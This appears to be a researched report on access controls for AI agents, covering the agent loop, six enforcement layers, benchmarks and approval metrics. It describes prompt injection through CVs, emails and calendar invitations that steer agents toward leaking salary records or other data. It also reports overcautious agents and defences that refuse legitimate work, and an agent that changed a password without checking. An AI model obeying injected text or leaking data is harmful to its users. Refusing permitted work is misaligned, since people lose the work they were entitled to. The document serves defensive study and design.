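# Access restrictions and usefulness in AI systems: what limits on data and tools cost, and which layer should enforce them

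## What an AI agent can reach and what an access control does

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In each round, the model either replies or requests a tool, which is ordinary software that reads a calendar, searches a database, sends an email or runs a program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves some messages and writes to the disk, steps that a model without tools could only describe.

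An access restriction limits the data an agent can read or the actions it can take. Developers and employers impose such limits because the tools that let an agent do useful work also let it do damage if an attacker manipulates it or it makes a mistake. The limits can also block useful work, since a task that needs the calendar fails if the agent cannot open it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between wider access, which helps an agent perform its tasks, and least privilege, the security principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires.

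### The agent loop

Suppose an office worker types this request to an assistant: "Summarise this week's meetings and send the summary to my manager." Call it Task A. Between the worker and the model sits the orchestrator, the software that runs the loop and passes on the model's requests. A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the model a block of text, the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and a description of each available tool.
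2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the calendar tool and supplies Monday's and Friday's dates as arguments.
3. The orchestrator extracts the name and the arguments, and ordinary code queries the calendar.
4. The orchestrator adds the result, here the text of the week's invitations, to the context and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model outputs another tool call, this time for the mail tool, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments. The mail software sends the message, the model writes a closing line to the worker, and the loop ends.

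Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the loop as a short algorithm, and their notation makes one fact easy to see. They treat the model as a function that takes a list of messages and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or a reply. They treat a tool *f* as a function that takes the current state *d* of all stored data, together with some arguments, and returns a new state and a result:

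*f*(*d*, arguments) = (*d*′, result)

The stored data *d* appears only in the tool's function. The model only outputs text, and other software must act on that text to open a file, send a message or change a mailbox.

Companies that sell models describe the same arrangement in their developer documentation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* says the code runs "on the application side", and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* says the developer's program executes the function.

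Software can therefore refuse any call between step 2 and step 3. Teaching material such as Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* routinely includes a check there, in which the application inspects and validates the request before executing it. In the version of their algorithm with added security, Costa and colleagues implement the refusal in a single line, which tests the proposed call against a policy before the tool runs. In their experiments, the software sent the model a notice of the refusal in place of the tool's result, so the agent could try something else.

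Who can block a tool call depends on whose computer runs the tool. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The developer turns on such a tool in the request, and a search has usually already run before the developer's software receives any record of it. A developer who wants to block a particular search therefore has to leave the tool off or rely on Anthropic's controls.

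### Authentication, authorization and access control

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Access control applies those permissions to each request and allows or blocks it.

In Task A, the assistant's request to send the summary arrives at the company's mail server with a token, a digital credential. The server checks the token to confirm that the request comes from this worker's assistant, which is authentication. The company's rule that assistants may write to colleagues but not to outside addresses is authorization. The access control is the server code that compares the recipient with the rule and drops the message if the rule forbids it. Security engineers use the term "enforcement point" for a component that can stop an access before it happens.

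In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The *access control* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms, which collects definitions from many standards, mostly describes a process of granting or denying specific requests, but it also gives "authorization" as a synonym. NIST defines authorization as both a permission that a system entity holds and the act of granting one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, keeps the terms separate because each corresponds to a different failure. For example, an agent can present a valid token and still lack permission for the specific action it is about to take, and a system that checks only the token will let it go ahead.

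A conventional program makes the calls its programmer wrote, while an agent's calls come from a model whose output varies with everything in its context, including text from strangers. In the same review, Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as one input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

### Reading, acting and following instructions

Reading data and acting on the world need separate treatment. A read brings information into the context, while an action changes something outside it, such as by sending a message, deleting a file or making a payment. In the notation above, a pure read leaves the stored data unchanged, so *d*′ = *d*. Surapani and colleagues treat both as events that need authorization, but note that their consequences differ. They also list a threat that requires both a read and an action, in which an agent reads data it is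 allowed to read and then passes it to a tool that transmits data.

Some tools both read and send data, so the boundary is less clear than the notation suggests. A web search, for example, retrieves information by sending a query to somebody else's computer. Costa and colleagues assume that an adversary may be able to observe tool calls and their arguments, and they mention website analytics as one place where a search can leave a public trace. If an agent put a salary figure into a search query, the figure would leave the company even though the agent never used a tool called "send".

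A restriction also differs from an instruction. A developer can write "never send salary data outside the company" into the standing instructions, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction is only more text in the model's context. Surapani and colleagues insist that neither a prompt nor a developer's system message counts as an enforcement point. Christodorescu and colleagues extend the argument to training, because training a model never to do something works only with some probability, which varies with the input. They imagine a probabilistic checker that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time; an attacker can look for the cases in the remaining 1%.

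Surapani and colleagues accept that models propose fewer unauthorized actions when trained to rank a developer's instructions above text from third parties. They would use such training as a first filter and have independent software make the final decision.

OpenAI recommends that developers not ask the model to fill in arguments that their own code already has. If the application already has the order number for a refund, the refund tool should have no field for it. OpenAI offers this as a way to make tool calls more reliable, but it can also work as a restriction. If the assistant in Task A has a mail tool that always writes to the manager and has no recipient field, the model cannot use that tool to write to anyone else, whatever text it has read.

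### The layers of an agent system

Surapani and colleagues identify six places in an agent system where a check can sit. Under slightly simpler names, these are the layers, listed here from the highest, nearest to the model and the user's request, to the lowest, nearest to the stored data:

- Model: training and instructions influence which calls the model proposes, and a guard directly beside it can screen each proposal.
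- Orchestrator: the software that runs the loop can refuse a call in the light of the task and the steps taken so far.
- Tool wrapper: code around a single tool checks the arguments of each call, such as the recipient of an email.
- Gateway: a server that stands in front of one or more tools applies rules to the calls that pass through it.
- Sandbox and network: settings in the operating system and the network limit which files, processes and addresses the agent's programs can reach.
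- Service that holds the data: the mail server or the salary database applies its own permissions to every request it receives.

### Prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes

Access restrictions protect against two dangers. The better known is prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes an agent who reads it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process. In direct injection, the attacker enters the text as a user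 of the system.

The weakness comes from how the loop feeds text to the model. Costa and colleagues describe how an agent's software labels each message with a role, such as user or tool, then joins the whole conversation into a single string before the model processes it, so the worker's request and the outsider's invitation end up in the same text. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent that attack with queries that keep commands and data apart inside the database engine, but a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can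 do.

Agents often need to follow instructions they find in incoming data, so a filter that removed every instruction would not solve the problem either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text that has to change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. They distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

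The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. David C treats the impact as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He describes the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. A clumsy injection into an agent with access to payments can do more damage than an ingenious one into an agent that can only access the weather forecast.

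The second danger is that the agent makes a mistake without any attacker involved. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread what the user wants or make calls that the task did not need. They ran agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without looking at the payment's subject line. The benchmark counted the task as completed, and the change broke no access rule. A restriction limits the damage an error can do, but it cannot correct an agent's bad judgement in using a permission it properly holds.

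### Two test tasks

Task A becomes harder if one of the week's invitations comes from someone outside the company and its description contains a request to find the salary records and send them to an outside address. The worker's task needs one tool to read the calendar, one to look up the manager's address and one to send mail. The attack needs the calendar tool too, because that tool brings its text into the agent's context. It also needs a tool that can read the salary records and a mail tool that accepts outside addresses. Costa and colleagues open with an almost identical case, in which the hostile text arrives by email.

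Malicious calendar invitations are a realistic threat. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, including data theft, against assistants built on Google's Gemini models. The attacks used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Google deployed defences after the disclosure, but *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, January 2026) reported another invitation attack that leaked private meeting data.

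Task B is "Do what is due today on my to-do list", where other people have written some of the items. It is based on another example from Costa and colleagues, which they use to show that an agent sometimes has to see data before it can choose its next step. The only tool that Task B certainly needs is the one that reads the list. If an item is to book a meeting room for Thursday, the agent needs to write to the calendar. If an item concerns an unpaid invoice, the agent needs the accounts and perhaps the payment system. Such a task is data-dependent, meaning that nobody can fix the correct steps until the agent has read some data. By contrast, in Task A the agent reads the calendar, writes a summary and sends it to the manager whatever the invitations contain.

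An assistant without calendar access is safe from the bad invitation but cannot do Task A. Narrower restrictions work better. If the assistant cannot access the salary database, the theft fails and the manager still gets the summary, but the assistant is no help to a payroll clerk with a legitimate question about salaries. Allowing mail only to colleagues also stops the theft, but it blocks any mail the worker needs to send to a customer. In Task B, even these choices are hard to make in advance because the permissions the agent needs depend on items it has not yet read. The user has also asked the agent to follow text that other people wrote, and a colleague's "send the new price list to our supplier" has the same form as an attacker's "send the salary list to this address".

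## How to measure the usefulness that a restriction costs

Anyone who judges a restriction needs to know how much legitimate work it blocks as well as how many attacks it stops. Researchers measure both by running an agent on simulated tasks, such as answering email or paying bills, with and without hostile text in the data.

### Utility and attack success

Most of them use three measures that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined for their benchmark:

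- Utility without attack, which papers call benign utility, is the fraction of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the fraction of attacked test cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, with no side effects from the attack.
- Attack success rate is the fraction of attacked test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

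In Task A, a run counts as a successful attack if the salary records reach the outside address. It counts towards utility only if the manager receives a correct summary and the records do not reach that address.

Attack success rate is a poor guide on its own, because a system that refuses every request scores a perfect zero. Such a system leaks no salary records, but it also never gives a manager a summary. Some real defences come close to refusing everything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 everyday tasks. The defences included filters, which are small models that scan tool results for injections. The table gives some of the results for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its last row shows a hypothetical system that refuses everything.

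| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On attack success alone, the ProtectAI filter looks excellent. It is useless in practice, because the tasks depended on helpful instructions from third parties and the filter could not tell them from attacks. PromptGuard2 shows why utility needs measuring twice. It costs nothing when nobody attacks, but when it detects an injection it discards the whole tool result, including whatever the task needed. An attacker can therefore use the defence itself to stop the work. (With 60 tasks, each one is worth 1.7 points in the first column, so a gap of a few points there means little.)

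An agent can also score well on a security test because it is overly cautious or incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they accepted them. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent had often put off payments because the request left out details, so they switched to instructions that told the agent it had enough information to act.

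*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) combines two of the measures into one "risk" score, the attack success rate divided by utility under attack. This ratio omits information a buyer would want. A system that blocks every attack scores zero whether it completes all of its tasks or one in a hundred, and a system that refuses everything has no score because the formula gives 0/0.

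### False denials, delay and approvals

A fall in utility shows that tasks failed, but not why. A false denial is the refusal of access that a task legitimately needed, and researchers usually have to read individual runs to find one. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, did this for a filter that rewrites tool results to remove suspicious instructions. They found nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the filter, even without an attack. In seven, the filter had kept the necessary information and the agent had made a mistake. In the other two, the filter had removed something the task needed. The paper also reports that the filter had no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with those two tasks, so measuring how well a filter classifies text can't replace checking completed work.

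Attackers can try to cause a false denial. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false warnings in untrusted content led agents to withhold legitimate actions, and that instructions to be cautious could make this worse. In Task A, the outsider might write in the invitation that sending calendar summaries breaks company policy. If the agent believes this, the manager gets no summary, but a test that checks only for stolen salary records would count the run as a successful defence.

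Stopping to ask the user differs from refusing, but many tests treat both as failures. Because their agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking, so their figures describe agents that get no help from a person. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, records tool calls, questions and refusals separately.

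Delay is easier to measure, in seconds or in tokens. Token counts also roughly indicate the price, because model companies charge by the token. Bhagwatkar and colleagues timed their filter against CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program and tracks the data that flows through it. On the same tasks under attack, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and the filter took 3,348 seconds. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an agent with no defence.

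Approval load is the number of times a person must approve something for the system to complete its tasks. It matters because a system can often avoid a false denial by asking, which takes the user's time and attention.

### AgentDojo and its flaws

Each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings has its own user tasks and attacker goals. One user task is to count the user's appointments on a given day and summarize their descriptions, which is close to the first half of Task A. One attacker goal is to email a security code to an outside address.

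The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting (Slack is the messaging service):

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and compares the simulated mailbox or bank account with its earlier state. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. Without an attack, the best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks lowered most models' completion rates by 10 to 25 percentage points.

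Part of that loss came from the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some injections overwrite content that the task needs. In one case, the hostile text replaces the items and amounts in a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attacker cannot pay it correctly. They also found success checks that were too strict. One requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so the run fails if the agent sends the right summary and then a second message. After they fixed both kinds of flaw, utility under attack for an undefended GPT-4o agent rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

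The original benchmark therefore understates how much work agents get done under attack, though overwritten content does not explain all of the 11-point difference. Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately give no credit for a run in which the attack has side effects, so a run with a second message caused by the attacker should fail under their definition. Bhagwatkar and colleagues would give credit for the correct summary and count the attacker's message only in the attack success rate.

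### Benchmarks in use in 2026

AgentDojo is still the common reference, but researchers now often run newer tests alongside it. *RAISED* (2026), on training models to resist injections, reports the same three measures. It uses AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an older set of single-step cases that Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticize because it came without any measure of utility. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark of longer tasks, with 560 attacked cases. *SecPO* (2026) uses AgentDojo, AgentDyn and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which has 50 simulated environments modelled on real software.

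Two AgentDojo scores may come from quite different tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a later version with 949 attacked cases. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a small model from Meta, also has 949 cases, but a second model rewrites each attack until it works, up to six times. *SecPO* tries its adaptive attacks on only 80 pairs of tasks. Adaptation makes a large difference. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a filter which had blocked every fixed attack on one agent let 28% through once the attacks adapted to it. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that threatening words in a harmless tool's name may also have changed AgentDojo's utility scores, but describes the effect as only suggestive.

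### Tasks that hidden data makes impossible

A better model can complete some of the tasks that an AI system fails under a restriction, but the restriction itself rules out others, however good the model is. Costa and colleagues give a definition that identifies this second group.

Suppose a system protects an agent's planner, the part that chooses tool calls, by hiding tool results from it. The software stores each result under a name, such as *result1*, and shows the planner only the name. The planner can still use that name in a later call, and the software fills in the content when the tool runs.

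Let *D* be the set of states that the stored data could be in when the task begins. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, each made up of tool calls and a final reply, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every one of these sets:

⋂ { *S*(*d*) : *d* ∈ *D* } ≠ ∅

If no sequence does, the task is data-dependent.

A planner that sees only names receives the same text whatever the data contain, so it cannot adapt its calls to the data. It can still complete data-independent tasks, where one sequence of calls works for all the data. In data-dependent tasks, no single sequence does, so any sequence the planner chooses will fail for some data, and it can succeed only by a lucky guess.

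Task A is data-independent. The planner can settle on these calls before anyone opens the calendar:

1. Read this week's invitations and store them as *result1*.
2. Have a separate model, which has no tools, summarise *result1* and store the summary as *result2*.
3. Look up the manager's address and store it as *result3*.
4. Mail *result2* to *result3*.

The outsider's invitation never reaches the planner, so it cannot make the planner look for salary records, but it does reach the model that writes the summary. Costa and colleagues note that hostile text could make such a model produce an empty summary, which would lower utility under attack even if no data were stolen.

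Task B is data-dependent because a room booking and an unpaid invoice require different sequences of actions, so a planner that cannot read the list cannot complete the task. A system can make some of these tasks possible again by giving the planner a small piece of information, such as a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that a planner can complete by only passing names along, 51 that also need a separate model to read the hidden text, and 20 that are data-dependent. Sixteen of the 20 are in the banking and Slack settings. Li and colleagues count only six tasks that need dynamic planning. For example, they treat "pay this bill" as static because the agent can predict that it will read a file and then send money.

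On either count, AgentDojo consists mostly of tasks like Task A, which favours defences that hide data or fix the plan in advance. AgentDyn puts those defences at a disadvantage because every one of its tasks requires the agent to change its plan as it reads. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, as one would expect from the definition. An employer choosing between defences needs to know how much of its own work resembles each benchmark.

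Ma and colleagues classify tasks by how much the user leaves open. They call a request "action-open" if the user names no action and defers to whatever the content says, as in Task B. Attacks succeeded much more often on action-open tasks than on those where the user had named the action. In Task B, the planner has to read the list to be of any use, but reading it exposes the agent to attack on the type of task where it is most vulnerable.

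### Counting approvals

A blocked call doesn't have to end a task if the system can ask a person to approve the call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that account for this. Several of these researchers also worked on the paper by Costa and colleagues, so they are partly defending their own kind of system.

Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks, and *v*ᵢ is the number of tool calls in its run on task *i* that fail the policy check and so need approval. Then:

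approval load = the sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when it can ask for approval any number of times.

Here is an invented example with two agents and five tasks. The cautious agent asks before every action that changes or sends something. The checking agent first checks where the data came from and who may read it, and asks only if the action fails that check.

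| Task | Completed by both? | Approvals, cautious agent | Approvals, checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | No | 4 | 2 |

The approval load is 6 for the cautious agent and 4 for the checking agent. Task 5 does not count, because Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to reject some calls and abandon a run that is getting nowhere. The completion rates are:

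| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Checking | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Approval load, like attack success, is zero for an agent that refuses everything, so it is informative only alongside a completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to correct a widely reported loss of usefulness. Earlier work had found that strict policy checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Those experiments measured the defended agent at TCR@0, because a failed check blocked its call and nobody could approve it. They measured the undefended agent at TCR@∞, because it ran every action it proposed, as if a person had approved them all. In the invented example, the same comparison would set the checking agent's 40% against the cautious agent's 80% and report a loss of 40 points. When both agents have the same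 approval allowance, the checking agent is 20 points ahead if neither may ask for approval, and they are level if both may ask freely. In the real tests, with OpenAI's o3-mini model, adding checks to a basic agent cut its approval load from 48.2 to 32.4 without reducing task completion.

The correction is sound if the alternative to policy checks is an agent that asks before every important action. Kolluri and colleagues say that real agents, such as GitHub Copilot, do this by default. But some users would otherwise run an agent that never asks, and those users do lose tasks in exchange for the extra protection. Asking has also become less standard since they wrote. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that on most plans its programming agent would by default no longer rely on the user to review each command.

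### Whether people approve correctly

The two measures also assume that people give the right answer when an agent asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues calculate them from runs without attacks and count every approval in a completed task as correct. Someone who approved everything without reading it would produce the same TCR@*k*. The figures are still fairly reliable measures of usefulness, unless people often refuse legitimate actions.

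The security side of the comparison is weaker. Kolluri and colleagues treat all their agents as equally secure because they assume a person would stop any call that came from an injection. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which could be reasonable, since most commands are probably safe. A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, and did worse as approval fatigue set in. If office workers did as badly with injected emails, they would let through about 86 in every 100. Approving a software command is a different job from checking the recipient of an email, so the rate may not carry over, but these figures don't support the assumption that people catch nearly everything.

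This objection applies most to the cautious agent, which depends on a person for all its protection, while the checking agent needs a person only for calls that fail its checks. The checking agent's TCR@0 involves no person, so it measures work done with the full protection of the policy. TCR@1 and above measure what an agent could complete safely if every approval were right.

Approval load also counts every question equally, however hard it is to answer. Kolluri and colleagues describe an agent working through a ten-item to-do list from an email. The agent can ask the user to approve each action separately or to vouch for the whole email once. In Task B, the single question would cut the load from ten to one. But if the user overlooks one hostile item, the system will treat it as trusted and carry it out with the rest.

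## Which layer should enforce a restriction

A company that wants to stop its assistant from emailing salary records can enforce the rule in several places, such as the software that runs the assistant, the mail tool or the mail server. Each layer has different information with which to apply the same rule, and the assistant has different ways around it. The choice of layer therefore affects how well the rule protects the records and how often it blocks legitimate emails.

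### Six enforcement points

The table compares a check at each of the six layers. It follows Surapani and colleagues, in simpler words.

| Enforcement point | Information it has | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | Name and arguments of each proposed tool call | Any call that the model proposes through it | Calls that take another route never reach it |
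| Orchestrator | The task, the steps so far and any work passed to other agents | A step that does not fit the task | It covers only agents that run in the same framework |
| Tool wrapper | Arguments of the calls to one tool | A forbidden recipient, file path or amount | It misses side effects inside the tool |
| Gateway | The address, object and method of a request, and the contents of its token | Requests outside the token's permissions or the gateway's rules | It may have no record of the task or of the text that prompted the call |
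| Sandbox and network | Files, processes and network addresses | Access to anything outside the permitted set, whatever program attempts it | It cannot tell what a permitted connection is for |
| Service that holds the data | The operation, the record and the credential | Any operation on its own data | The credential often shows only who holds it, not who asked or why |

Surapani and colleagues conclude from this comparison that a check placed closer to the resource and farther from the model generally has more power to enforce its decision but less information about the task. They base this rule on comparing designs, not on an experiment, and it has exceptions.

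Suppose a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write access rules at that level. The web request that follows a click describes the action much better. They point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to web requests, with help from the developers of each site. In this case the lower layer has more useful information, so an engineer should look for the level at which the software names actions clearly, even if it isn't the highest.

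### Task A at each enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues trace an attack that closely resembles the one in Task A. Their user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system lets the agent read only that week's calendar, and it labels the invitations as untrusted when they arrive. When the agent proposes to read the salary, the system blocks it because the agent has no permission to read the salary database and the request stems from untrusted text. The system blocks the email on similar grounds, and neither block requires any software to recognise the invitation as an attack.

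Their user never asked the agent to send anything, so every email was unauthorized. In Task A, the worker wants a summary to reach the manager, so the agent can't refuse to send email simply because nobody asked for it. A rule that kept untrusted text out of all outgoing mail would also block the summary, which consists of text from the invitations, including the outsider's. Surapani and colleagues also propose that an agent should need fresh authorization to write or send anything after it has read untrusted content. In Task A, the worker might then have to give that authorization on every run.

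The comparison below changes the published trace in two more ways. First, it adds the sandbox, which the trace leaves out. Second, the agent has already read the salary records, as it could have done if the worker is allowed to see them and the salary database checks only the worker's credential. The agent now proposes two emails, one with the summary to the manager and one with the salary records to the outsider.

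A guard running alongside the model can inspect each email's recipient and text, but it has no record of where the recipient's address came from unless the orchestrator supplies a history. If the agent hands the job to a second agent with its own mail tool, the call may bypass the guard.

The orchestrator has the worker's request, the directory lookup that returned the manager's address, and the invitation that contained the outsider's address. It can allow the manager's address because the request called for that lookup, and refuse the outsider's because it appeared only in the invitation.

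A tool wrapper can allow email only to colleagues. This rule separates the two emails, but it doesn't depend on the task, so it would also block a quote to a customer and let the salary records go to a colleague who has no right to them.

The gateway receives a valid token with either email. Surapani and colleagues note that unless the token carries more information, the gateway must either refuse all outside mail or let the outsider's message through. The mail server has the same problem, but it can still refuse a message that bypassed the orchestrator.

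Both emails travel from the same program to the same mail server, so a sandbox that permits this connection permits both. The sandbox would still stop a script that tried to send the salary file directly to the attacker's computer.

| Check | Summary to the manager | Salary records to the outsider | Quote to a customer, at the worker's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator that records where each address came from | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
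| Wrapper, gateway or mail server with a colleagues-only rule | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| Wrapper, gateway or mail server with no rule on recipients | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Sandbox that permits the mail server | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The orchestrator gets all three right because the worker specified who should receive each message. Task B is harder because a legitimate supplier's address may come from the to-do list, and an attacker's address would come from there too. Unless the list records who wrote each item, the orchestrator has to treat the two addresses alike or ask the user.

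### The argument for several layers

Task A illustrates a more general argument:

1. Whether an access is proper depends on the task.
2. Lower layers have no information about the task.
3. So a lower layer on its own must refuse some proper accesses or allow some improper ones.
4. The model has the task in its context, but the text it reads can steer it.
5. So no single layer is enough.

Step 3 follows logically from the first two. If a layer has the same information about two accesses, any fixed rule must give both the same answer, and if only one access is proper, that answer is wrong for one of them. For example, a gateway that does not read the text of emails cannot distinguish the customer's quote from the outsider's salary records, so it must allow both or block both.

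*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. Fixed rules about destinations can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. If the agent pasted the salary records into the manager's summary, the summary would still go to the correct recipient and pass even the orchestrator's address check. To catch this, the system would have to track the data itself.

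### Rules that do not depend on the task

The first premise is too strong if it covers every access. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files of 64 software projects, which tell coding agents how to behave. They found 1,127 rules that software could check by watching what the agent does or what its files contain, and sorted them by the context that each rule needs:

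| Context needed | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | Never push changes directly to the main version of the code |
| The project | 64.2% | Run the full test suite before saving a set of changes |
| The current task | 9.4% | Do not update dependencies without approval |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of rules can cover only the first group, which seems too pessimistic. A project's test command rarely changes between requests, so an engineer could fill in many of the project rules once and let a lower layer enforce them. This suggests that few rules depend on the current task. Office work may differ, since the right recipient of an email changes with almost every request.

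### Passing the task down

The second premise holds only if the lower layers have no information about the task. A higher layer can provide that information by attaching a token to the request that describes the permitted action. Surapani and colleagues found that published standards can carry structured permissions like this, but that as of August 2026 none provided a way to translate a natural-language task into such a permission.

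Something therefore has to turn "send the summary to my manager" into a permission to write to one address. If a language model does this, it helps write its own limits, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could widen them. The danger is smaller if the translation uses only trusted text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes Conseca, a system that works this way. It would suit Task A, where the request names every step, but not Task B, where the steps depend on the data.

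Some designs pass the decision down to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a higher-level check uses the agent's identity, the source of its inputs and the tool's declared needs to compute a list of permitted system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The kernel enforces the list from the moment the tool starts, so even a malicious tool cannot exceed it. The guarantee covers only system calls. Sending either of the two emails in Task A would probably require the same calls, in which case the kernel would allow both.

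Zheng and colleagues built and tested a similar arrangement called ActPlane. A language model turns written instructions into precise rules, and the kernel applies them to every program the agent starts. For example, one rule stops the agent from committing code (saving a set of changes) unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

For the test, the researchers chose 38 rules and generated five recordings of a coding agent's work for each. Two obeyed the rule, and three broke it directly in a tool call, inside a script, or in a hidden step behind an innocent-looking command. They replayed each recording under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five more steps to see whether it would correct itself. One of the systems was FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built.

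| System | Where it checks | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model judging each call | Tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | Tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Tool call, using labels on data | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 18 |

All five systems did about equally well on direct violations. The three that check tool calls caught almost no hidden violations, because the forbidden step happened inside a program that an acceptable call had started. Zheng and colleagues designed the test to include hidden violations, so the size of their system's lead partly reflects that choice. A language model judged the outcomes, though people reviewed a sample and agreed with it.

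The fourth row shows that enforcing a rule at a low layer can make an agent less useful even when the refusals are correct. Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent received only a generic error and complied after fewer than a third of those refusals. With messages such as "run the tests first", it complied after 98%. The table counts a violation as corrected only if the agent went on to obey the rule, so a violation that the kernel stopped can still count as uncorrected. The person waiting for the code would not be satisfied with an unexplained refusal, even if a security team might be.

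Explanations may also have disturbed compliant runs, since the full version disturbed 18 and the silent version only one. Zheng and colleagues blame overly broad rules, but that doesn't explain the difference, because both versions used the same engine. The difference may arise because many of the rules only send the agent a notice, and the silent version sent none.

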